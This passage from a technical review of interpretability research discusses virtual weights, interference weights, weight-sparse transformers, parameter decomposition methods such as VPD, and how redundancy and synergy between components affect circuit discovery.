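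The channels carry simple signals. Scaling the output of component 8.10.1 up or down made the name-mover avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence, regardless of what the name was. With longer lists of objects, scaling one component could shift attention only to the first or the last item. Merullo and colleagues had to set components from three heads together to shift attention to the items in between. This suggests the S-inhibition heads each supply part of the signal for a position, but the experiment doesn't measure an interaction term.

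The method did not work for key composition. Previous-token head 4.11 feeds induction head 5.5, yet none of its components stood out. This may be because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before. That may take many directions, whereas a position signal can fit into one or two.

The method also gives leads that are hard to confirm, because a high score shows only where one head could influence another. Starting from a known S-inhibition component, Merullo and colleagues could pick out much of the rest of the IOI circuit from the weights, though they judged this by eye. When they looked for other heads strongly connected to name-mover 9.9, head 8.3 scored highest. Deleting the component responsible for that score changed the attention difference on IOI by less than 0.01. The head seems to do something else, since it attends to words that could plausibly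 come next, such as "pork" after "I am eating". But pushing the residual stream along its output direction affected the name-mover only slightly on average, and inconsistently across texts.

Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. These models have no single fixed QK matrix, so the query and key scores cannot be computed this way.

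### Adding activations to the graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a graph from a single forward pass, using activations as well as weights. They treat attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation, which compares the residual stream with a set of keys, uses the results to choose among a set of values, and adds up the chosen values. For a head, the keys and values come from token positions. For an MLP, the keys are its neurons' incoming weights and the values are their outgoing weights. Freezing the model's choices on a given input leaves a linear computation, in which each component's contribution to every later component is a separate term.

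The score for an edge into an attention head is the standard deviation, across positions, of how strongly the earlier component's output matches the head's query, because adding the same amount to every match leaves the attention unchanged. For an edge into an MLP, the score is the length of the earlier component's output after it is multiplied by the MLP's incoming weights.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested these scores on Pythia, a family of language models with public weights. They summed each component's scores into all later heads and, separately, into all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's output from the input of those heads or MLPs only, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Across 156 such knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the summed score and the drop in performance was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs, where 1 would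 mean identical rankings. In four smaller Pythia models, the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.96.

These correlations are high, but they are averages of within-layer correlations, each computed from only five components that Chen, Plaat and van Stein picked to cover the range of scores. A spread-out sample makes a high correlation easier to get. Pooling all the components gives 0.76 for attention and 0.87 for MLPs. More importantly for predicting interactions, the test adds up all of a component's outgoing edges, so it shows that the scores identify influential components, but not that they identify which pairs communicate.

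In a second experiment, Chen, Plaat and van Stein examined particular connections. On 100 IOI prompts, they traced credit for a head's output back to the earlier heads that fed its query, key and value inputs. The highest-ranked S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 among the query inputs to the name-movers. A previous-token head appeared among the key inputs to the induction heads 98% of the time, with a median rank of 3. Including activations therefore revealed the key composition that Merullo and colleagues could not isolate from the weights.

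These rankings leave out the heads in layer 0, which would otherwise fill the top places. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the IOI prompts with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Duplicate-token head 3.0 supplied 4.4% of the credit entering the S-inhibition heads on the IOI prompts, but only 0.2% on the others. Head 0.1 supplied 10.8% on the IOI prompts and 14.7% on the others. Layer-0 heads seem to act as a constant offset whatever the task. A large contribution on an input therefore doesn't prove that a head has a causal role on that input.

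### Interference weights

The strongest reason to distrust virtual weights comes from Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a model small enough for them to calculate every virtual weight and estimate its effect. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation, so each path through it is an exact product of matrices. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a set of features trained to reproduce the MLP's output with only a few active at a time, and passed any remaining error on to the output as a correction.

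The model has 2.9 million parameters. Written out as separate connections between its 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 possible outputs, it has about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to outputs | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21 million |
| Features to outputs | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions to outputs, through the four heads | 84 million |
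| Tokens and positions to features, through the four heads | 84 million |
| Query–key matches between tokens and positions, in the four heads | 105 million |

Training could not have set 331 million values independently with 2.9 million parameters. Thousands of tokens and features share 256 dimensions, so most of their directions cannot be orthogonal. If the directions were random, two of them would typically have a cosine of 1/√256, or about 0.06. Among the 17 million pairs of 4,096 senders and 4,096 receivers, a few would exceed 0.3 by chance. Some virtual weights will therefore be large without being useful. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

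Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs instead favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The example involves only tokens and outputs, so a badly trained transcoder can't explain it.

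Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate useful weights from interference. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w leading directly to an output, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to that output. The average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. The formula shows how a large weight can be ineffective. Suppose the source is active with s = 1. A weight of 4 towards an output with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.0008, while a weight of 1 towards an output with a probability of 0.2 contributes 0.08, a hundred times as much. Other paths have already ruled out the unlikely token, so a strong vote for it hardly matters.

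A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. This is the more direct measure, but it takes a lot of compute, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating the average requires a lot of text.

The "utions" weight has negative helpfulness and is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". "T" ranks first by effectiveness and "E" second, and both are common continuations.

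Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. The largest weights sometimes made sense. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the beginnings of Chinese characters. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens.

Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature detects newlines in blocks of code, and its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Nearly the same input arrives through attention with the opposite sign, so the two add up to a roughly constant value. Ranking the graph's edges by strength would therefore put the wrong inputs first. The feature is controlled by evidence of code from attention, together with strong negative weights that keep it off for other kinds of white space.

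Effectiveness is much better than magnitude for choosing which weights to discard. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and within each kind of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the effectiveness range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

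Keeping 30% of the virtual weights still leaves about 99 million, which is 34 times the number of parameters in the model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average, though most help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That would still leave 8 million weights for a one-layer model, and the estimate assumes that the effects of removing many weights add up.

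The study does not test composition between heads because its model has only one layer. Its objection should still apply to composition, since heads in larger models communicate through the same kind of narrow residual stream. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, connect features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between pieces of weight matrices, which would affect any static measure of how strongly those pieces interact.

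This is a serious problem for a graph meant to reveal modules, because a clustering algorithm that uses the size of virtual weights would count the link from "IN" to "utions" among the strongest in the network. Using effectiveness as the edge strength would remove most such links, but it requires running the model on a lot of text, and Turner and colleagues say that it does not scale well to the largest models. Multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two ends are active together takes less compute and gives quite similar results. Both methods use data from running the model, so the graph is no longer a prediction from weights alone.

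### Training with fewer weights

One can also limit interference during training instead of filtering it out afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

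They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit. Circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing just the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

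The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type. This wiring suggests synergy between the two neurons, because the information from each is of little use to the head without the other.

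Other circuits were harder to isolate. The string circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of its four main components. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find such a circuit without data from the task. The circuit for counting nested brackets has six main channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it from the weights alone.

With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser shrank the circuits but also made the model less capable, raising its pretraining loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and lowered the loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues have not yet found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect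 the method to produce frontier models. Circuits in weight-sparse models can also be unfaithful to what the model computes, according to a replication by Drori that Turner and colleagues cite.

A sparse model is a different network from the one researchers usually want to understand. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them at every layer. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

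## Splitting weights into mechanisms that are used together

Parameter decomposition divides the weights of an existing network, whereas weight-sparse training produces a new network that is easier to divide. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any input. Researchers can then group the pieces that the network tends to need at the same time. These groups are also modules, but they are defined by which pieces are used together rather than by strong weights between them.

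In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues were the first to decompose a whole language model in this way, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### Rank-one pieces and causal importance

A rank-one matrix has one reading direction, V, and one writing direction, U. It measures how far its input points along V and outputs that amount of U. Parameter decomposition approximates each weight matrix W by a sum of such matrices, called subcomponents:

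W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

The singular value decomposition that Merullo and colleagues used also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but the number of pieces can't exceed the matrix's rank, and their directions must be orthogonal. Parameter decomposition has neither restriction, which matters when a network packs many features into few dimensions. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions. Its encoding matrix has rank 2, but parameter decomposition finds five subcomponents in it, one for each input.

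A second network, trained alongside the subcomponents, predicts which of them matter. At each token position it gives every subcomponent a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the output, and 0 means that removing all or part of it would make no difference. To check these predictions, the training procedure multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

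m = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. If the predictions are right, the model's output stays about the same whatever the values of r.

### The four requirements

VPD trains the subcomponents to meet four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How VPD enforces it |
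|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The pieces add up to the original weights | A leftover matrix absorbs any difference, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Minimal | Few pieces matter on any one input | A penalty on causal importance |
| Mechanistically faithful | The output survives the removal of any combination of unimportant pieces | Training with random and worst-case masks |
| Simple | Each piece does as little computing as possible | Rank-one pieces, and a penalty on pieces that matter often |

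The third requirement is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose that two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does damage, so VPD has to treat both as important. (If performance is 1 with both or neither and 0 with only one, the interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2. This looks like strong synergy, although the pair contributes nothing.)

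The requirement also rules out inventing a separate piece for every training example, designed to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. Each piece would work perfectly with all the others removed, but would explain nothing about how the model computes its answer. These pieces fail the requirement because leaving some of the others switched on would spoil the output.

### From attributions to adversarial masks

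The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made each component a full set of network weights, so every component used as much memory as the network itself. It estimated importance from gradients, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components would be active on each input. In toy networks, APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

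*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) fixed these problems by introducing rank-one subcomponents, learned causal importance and random masks. Its method, SPD, recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network it was tested on, including two that were too difficult for APD.

Random masks rarely remove the most damaging combination of subcomponents. In decompositions trained with random masks alone, an optimiser could find masks that made the output worse than random. VPD therefore searches for the most damaging masks during training and trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

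Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, however. Unused mechanisms still add a little noise to a model's output. This noise mostly cancels out, but an unrestricted search could remove all the noise of one sign and keep the rest. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same values of r for every example in a batch, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting noise on single examples.

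VPD also adds a penalty on subcomponents that matter often. Some rank-one subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along V and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Penalising total importance does not favour splitting them, because the penalty is the same for one subcomponent that matters on four tokens as for two that matter on two tokens each. The new penalty is s × log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that matters s times in a batch. In this example, it is 4 × log₂5 ≈ 9.3 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 2 × log₂3 ≈ 6.3 in total for the two separate ones.

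### How well the decomposition works

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. VPD split 24 of its weight matrices into subcomponents, but not those that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position.

The original model's loss is 2.71. It rises to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. Worst-case masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original output, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for these masks and 40 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore still matter a great deal.

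The choice of masks also affects how large a circuit appears to be. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 59%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else removed. They found six, which together predicted "her" with a probability of 90%. With worst-case masks on the rest of the model, the probability fell below 0.05%, because the six can promote "her" but can't suppress the other words that the rest of the model would promote. A search that used worst-case masks kept 150 subcomponents.

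### Grouping subcomponents by joint use

Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may span several. To find such mechanisms, VPD starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups. It treats a group as important at a token position if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01 there. It counts how often each pair of groups is important at the same position, and these counts form the coactivation matrix.

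The best grouping is the one that gives the shortest description of what the model uses. Its cost is

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂k + α × r)

where s is the number of positions at which the group is important, k is the number of groups, and r is now the group's rank, approximately its number of subcomponents. The log₂k term is the number of bits needed to say which group is in use. The other term is the cost of describing the group's contents, and α sets how much that counts.

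Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so log₂k = 10, and α = 5. Two subcomponents, each in its own group, are each important at 100 positions. Their combined description length is 2 × 100 × (10 + 5) = 3,000. Merging them gives a group that has rank 2 and is important wherever either subcomponent is.

| Positions where both are important | Positions where either is | Cost if merged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
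| 80 | 120 | 120 × (10 + 10) = 2,400 | merge |
| 50 | 150 | 150 × (10 + 10) = 3,000 | no difference |
| 20 | 180 | 180 × (10 + 10) = 3,600 | keep apart |

(This ignores the tiny saving from having one group fewer.) In general, if a fraction c of each subcomponent's important positions is shared with the other, merging pays when

α < c ÷ (1 − c) × log₂k ÷ 2

The algorithm usually picks one of the few lowest-cost merges at random, because always taking the lowest-cost one can lead to a poor overall grouping. It continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost.

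This objective does not depend on how large the weights are or whether two subcomponents are connected. VPD can therefore group two subcomponents that never affect each other if the model needs them at the same positions, whereas spectral clustering can group two neurons that are never active together. Joint use is a reason to look for an interaction, but the subcomponents' effects may simply add.

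The clustering also compares subcomponents' importance only at the same token position, so it can easily miss that a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent work together across positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups because most subcomponents were interpretable without them. They also did not tune α carefully. One of the few groups they describe contains subcomponents from the value matrices of layers 1 and 2 that matter mainly on opening angle brackets. The grouping remains largely untested as a way to find modules.

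### Predicting attention from pairs of subcomponents

Bushnaq and colleagues made their clearest predictions about interactions without using the groups. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits every attention score, the match between two positions before the softmax, into a sum with one term for each pair of query and key subcomponents:

term = (query subcomponent's activation) × (match between their writing directions) × (key subcomponent's activation)

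This term is the pair's interaction strength, which depends on the data. It is exactly the interaction term for the attention score as long as the layer's input stays the same. The same is true for two heads that write to opposite sides of a match.

The static interaction strength multiplies the match between the writing directions by the lengths of the reading directions. The only information it takes from data is the usual sign of each activation, so it is the same for every input. Because the model uses rotary position embeddings, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate a separate strength for each head and for each distance between the two tokens.

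In layer 1 they examined query subcomponent 316 (q:316) and key subcomponent 329 (k:329). q:316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%. Their static interaction strength is high for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones. This pattern is clearest in the head that attends most to the previous token, but it also appears in several other heads. This suggests that the pair makes the heads attend to recent tokens.

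Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. Subtracting just the q:316–k:329 term from the attention scores had a similar effect to removing q:316.

This is good evidence that a mechanism can span several heads and that we can learn what it does from the weights. But it was not a blind prediction, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose the pair for having large weights and mattering often before they looked at its static interaction strength. The decomposition was also learned from data, so even the static strength is not a prediction from the original weights alone. Finally, the experiment measured attention, and an interaction in attention scores may have a different sign or size in the model's output.

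Bushnaq and colleagues compared several heads that all attend to the previous token. The directions that the heads read from and write to overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, slightly less for reading and slightly more for writing. The heads may therefore be copying different information from the same token, rather than being redundant.

The same query subcomponent, q:316, also interacts with k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words, and matters on 16% of tokens. Their interaction is strongest at longer distances and makes most heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Removing q:316 therefore disrupts two behaviours, while subtracting a single interaction term isolates one of them.

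### Active without being important

Another query subcomponent, q:308, activates strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it is usually important only after words like "it", "there" or "here". For example, its activation is high in both "it was announced" and "he was excited", but it is typically important only in the first.

The static interaction strengths explain why. The strongest distance-dependent interactions of q:308 are with k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If none of these words has appeared, the key activation is small, and so is its product with the query activation. The query and key subcomponents behave like the inputs to an AND gate. The weights show which keys can complete the pair, and the activations are needed to tell whether a given sentence contains one.

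The detector is crude, since a linking verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key subcomponents also overlap, because both respond to "it" before a linking verb. Their contributions to any one attention score add together, so their interaction term for that score is zero. Either might still be able to replace the other in its effect on the model's output, and testing this would require removing them separately and together.

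### Interactions in the rest of the model

Bushnaq and colleagues did remove one pair of MLP subcomponents both separately and together. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket, ">", with a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent from layer 3 or one from layer 2 lowers this to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The sign of the interaction term depends on how one measures performance:

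| Measure of performance | Interaction term |
|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = +0.19 |
| Log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | −0.03 |
| Log-probability, ln p | −0.42 |

The same four measurements can make the pair look synergistic, nearly additive or redundant, depending on the measure of performance. This is a single prompt, but it shows that a prediction of synergy or redundancy means little until one has chosen that measure.

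The layer-2 subcomponent affects the output directly and also feeds the layer-3 mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues traced such connections with gradients. A gradient gives a single number for how one subcomponent affects another on a particular input, and this hides any nonlinear interaction. For example, a nearly saturated softmax can make the gradient tiny even when removing the earlier subcomponent would have a large effect.

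An appendix to their paper begins to study nonlinear interactions between subcomponents directly, at the MLP neurons. Preliminary results suggest that these interactions tend to be simpler than in the worst case, even though VPD does not train for this. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that training for removability simplifies the interactions indirectly, because removing arbitrary combinations of many subcomponents would be hard if many of them interacted. They consider the evidence far from definitive.

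### Do different runs find the same pieces?

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, decomposing it with different random seeds should produce the same pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with five seeds. They matched each piece with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What they compared | After training | Before training |
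|---|---|---|
| Reading directions (V) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Writing directions (U) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Clustered groups | 0.32 | not given |

The agreement is well above the baseline but far from complete. The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Transcoders trained to predict the model's outputs did slightly worse than VPD's directions, at 0.35 to 0.44, but those trained in the usual way, on each layer's activations, reached 0.61 to 0.81.

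Some disagreement between runs is harmless. The toy network with five inputs also contains a rank-two identity matrix, which splits into a sum of two rank-one pieces in many ways. The pieces need not match, because only their sum matters. Vigouroux and Sharkey also suggest that the writing directions of the query and key matrices can drift together and still match each other. An interaction could then be more stable than the directions of the subcomponents involved.

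Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network's weights have a single correct decomposition into mechanisms. Neural networks may be easy to train because many different settings of their weights work equally well, and there may likewise be many equally faithful ways to decompose those weights. If so, a module found in one run could be real even though other ways of dividing the weights are equally valid.

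### Decomposing only part of a model

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey developed a targeted version that finds only the mechanisms needed for chosen inputs. For each weight matrix, a catch-all component holds whatever the subcomponents leave out. This component stays on for ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the training procedure removes it in whatever way does the most damage, so the subcomponents have to account for the model's behavior without it.

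Vigouroux and Sharkey used this method to find the mechanisms for CSS, a language for styling web pages, in the same 67-million-parameter model. This took about 7% as much compute as the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. With only these switched on, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on every other language they tried.

They also decomposed a 12-layer model using two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers normally complete with "np" and "pd". Some subcomponents mattered for only one of the prompts. Swapping the writing directions within two pairs of these subcomponents made the model complete each prompt with the other's abbreviation and had little effect on most other text. Training had not optimised for this result, so it is a good test of whether the subcomponents do what they appear to do.

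The data used affects how finely the method divides a model. A targeted decomposition of the four-layer model on both prompts found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. One reason is that two subcomponents in the same matrix can merge if they are always active together and in constant proportion in the chosen data. Other text might have shown that they belong to separate mechanisms.

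All versions of parameter decomposition may also overlook redundancy. Suppose either of two mechanisms, A and B, is enough to produce the right output. If A counts as important and B does not, the output stays right however B is changed, which meets the requirement of mechanistic faithfulness. The penalty on importance then favours leaving B out of the set of important mechanisms.

To see whether this happens, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training so that both learned the task. They then looked for subcomponents whose removal did little harm to the full network but much more harm when only the important subcomponents were switched on. They found many, so the decomposition had left out backup mechanisms. The CSS decomposition showed signs of the same problem, but the 12-layer model did not. The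 test can detect only backups that compensate almost completely.

This is a particular problem for modules based on joint use. If a decomposition marks a backup as unimportant whenever the main mechanism is working, the two will rarely be important at the same time, so clustering will tend to put them in separate groups even though they are highly redundant.

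## What a module structure predicts about redundancy and synergy

The effect of removing two components together depends on how they are connected and on how later parts of the network respond to their signals. Grouping components by their weights or by their joint use does not determine this effect. The connections and responses are easy to work out exactly in small artificial units, which suggest what a division into modules can and can't predict in a trained network.

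### Four ways to connect two components

In the toy gates described earlier, two components send signals to the same unit. The interaction term is 0 if the signals add, −1 if either signal alone saturates the unit (OR), and +1 if the unit needs both to pass its threshold (AND). The fourth possibility is a series connection, in which the first component feeds the second. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a component is present and 0 when it is absent, the output is v = x₁ × x₂, and the interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

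Two components in series interact even if both are linear. Suppose the first doubles its input and the second triples the result. An input of 1 produces 6 when both are present and 0 when either is missing, so the interaction term is +6. Linear components in parallel don't interact unless something nonlinear comes after them.

In a transformer, a series connection is rarely this clean. The first component's output reaches the logits directly as well as through the second component, and the second component also reads what the rest of the model has written. A simple description is

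v = d × x₁ + c × x₂ + k × x₁ × x₂

where d is the first component's direct effect, c is what the second contributes without the first, and k is what the second adds because of the first. The interaction term is k. It is positive if the first component makes the second more useful. If the first already supplies the answer and the second does less in response, k is negative, and the pair looks redundant even though one feeds the other.

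When two parallel components push a later unit in the same direction, the sign of their interaction term depends on the shape of the unit's response. The term is zero if the response is linear, negative if it flattens out, and positive if it gets steeper. If the components push in opposite directions, the signs reverse.

A single unit can do all of these things. Suppose a unit outputs its input, limited to between 0 and 1. It receives a signal of 1 from each of two components, plus a background input from its bias and the rest of the network.

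| Background input | Output with both | With either one alone | With neither | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **+1** |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **−1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weights from the two components are the same in every row, so a grouping based on them can predict at most how strongly the pair may interact, not the sign of the interaction. The background can also change from one input to the next.

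### Interactions without an edge, and edges without an interaction

Two heads in one layer, like two neurons in one layer, can interact without a direct edge if both feed into a later nonlinear unit. An edge doesn't guarantee an interaction. The receiving unit may be switched off on every relevant input, as in the first row of the table, or the sender's signal may never vary, in which case mean ablation of the sender changes nothing.

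*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes composable edges from parallel ones. Two edges are composable if one enters a component and the other leaves it, so that a signal can travel along both. Patching the later edge can overwrite the effect of patching the earlier one. Patching one of two parallel edges does not change the message on the other, but their effects can still interact in a later nonlinear step.

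The simplest parallel case is a pair of edges that enter the same input of the same component. For small changes,

interaction term ≈ Δm₁ᵀ · Q · Δm₂

where Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes that patching makes to the two messages. Q is the matrix of second derivatives of performance with respect to the shared input, so it measures the curvature of everything downstream. Every pair of edges into that input has the same Q, and only the messages differ. The match between a query and a key, aᵀ·QK·b, has the same form.

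The approximation needs a smooth response, so it fails at the kink of a ReLU, although the four-term difference is still well defined there. For larger changes, one has to average the curvature over all combinations of partly patched messages. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* derives a matching formula for the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it.

That paper also reports a good check on the prediction that additive wiring gives zero interaction, using Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction between a component and the rest of the model was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, interaction can arise only where an operation combines a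 component's output with something else that the corrupted input changes, for example by comparing two counts.

Tan and colleagues used their analysis to motivate a new way of finding circuits. They trained a graph neural network on 25 model-task pairs with known circuits, then used it to score the edges of 16 unseen pairs. The network passed information between connected edges before scoring them, a step called message passing. Its median AUROC, roughly the chance that an edge in the circuit scores higher than one outside it, was 0.946, compared with 0.926 without this step.

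The difference was larger when the predicted circuit could have no more edges than the true one. Median precision, the share of chosen edges that were correct, was 0.534 with message passing and 0.381 without it. Median recall, the share of the true circuit found, was 0.462 with message passing and 0.300 without it.

Knowing how edges connect evidently helps identify a circuit, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions may not be the reason. An established gradient method that analyses each model separately also had a higher median AUROC. The test models were trained to reproduce compiled programs, which may contain fewer interactions than ordinary language models.

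### How much stronger interactions within modules should be

The curvature formula gives a rough idea of how much a grouping should matter, because the size of an interaction depends on the product of two messages. In the earlier example network, each of the two groups has two inputs and two hidden units, with weights of 1 within groups and 0.1 between them. We assume every hidden unit has the same curvature and matters equally to the output.

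Two inputs in the same group both connect to two hidden units with weights of 1 and to two more with weights of 0.1. The products of their weights add up to 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.01 = 2.02. For two inputs in different groups, one weight is 1 and the other is 0.1 in all four hidden units, so the products add up to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Interactions within a group are thus about five times as strong as those between groups, although the weights differ by a factor of ten.

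Real networks should show a much smaller difference. In the pruned MNIST perceptrons that Filan and colleagues clustered into 12 modules, about 74% of the weight at a typical module's neurons connected them to other modules. If that weight is spread evenly over the other eleven modules, the same calculation makes interactions within modules only about 1.5 times as strong as those between them. This crude estimate ignores layers and the cancellation of positive and negative weights, but it suggests that even a statistically clear clustering may not help much in predicting how strongly a particular pair interacts.

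### What circuit discovery misses

Chen and colleagues use their AND, OR and ADDER gates to predict which edges a circuit-discovery method will miss. Noising can miss edges of an OR gate, because removing one edge has no effect while the other still works.

How many redundant edges a search misses depends on the method. A greedy search discards the first edge of a redundant pair, which makes the second essential, so it keeps the second. Methods that train a mask also tend to keep only one, because they are trained to favor small circuits. Gradient methods miss both, because they estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact. Denoising misses edges of AND gates in the same way.

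The gates also explain why two common tests of a circuit can select different edges. A circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs every edge of its AND gates but only one edge of each OR gate. For a circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour, the requirements for AND and OR gates are reversed, and both kinds of circuit need every ADDER edge.

Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on three tasks: IOI, choosing a year later than a given one, and making a pronoun agree with its subject. They extracted circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges with a method of each type, using either noising alone or both noising and denoising. Removing a circuit found with both did more damage than removing one with the same number of edges found with noising alone. The gap was largest for the gradient method, as expected if noising makes that method miss every OR edge.

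They also extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds, because the choice between interchangeable edges should be partly random. With 1,000 edges on IOI, circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by more edges than the combined circuits did. The gap averaged about 90 edges for the mask method, 22 for the greedy search and 5 for the gradient method. This fits the explanation well, including the small gap for the gradient method, which should leave out OR edges altogether instead of picking one at random.

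The combined circuits generally reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits. This is expected, because a circuit needs only one edge of each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour. But Chen and colleagues admit that it makes the practical advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate.

ADDER gates contributed the most to the output. OR gates usually joined components in nearby layers, while ADDER gates spanned the longest distances. But the proportions of the three gate types depended heavily on the method. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of each, whereas the mask method found mostly ADDER edges, so we can't use these counts to measure how much of GPT-2 small is redundant.

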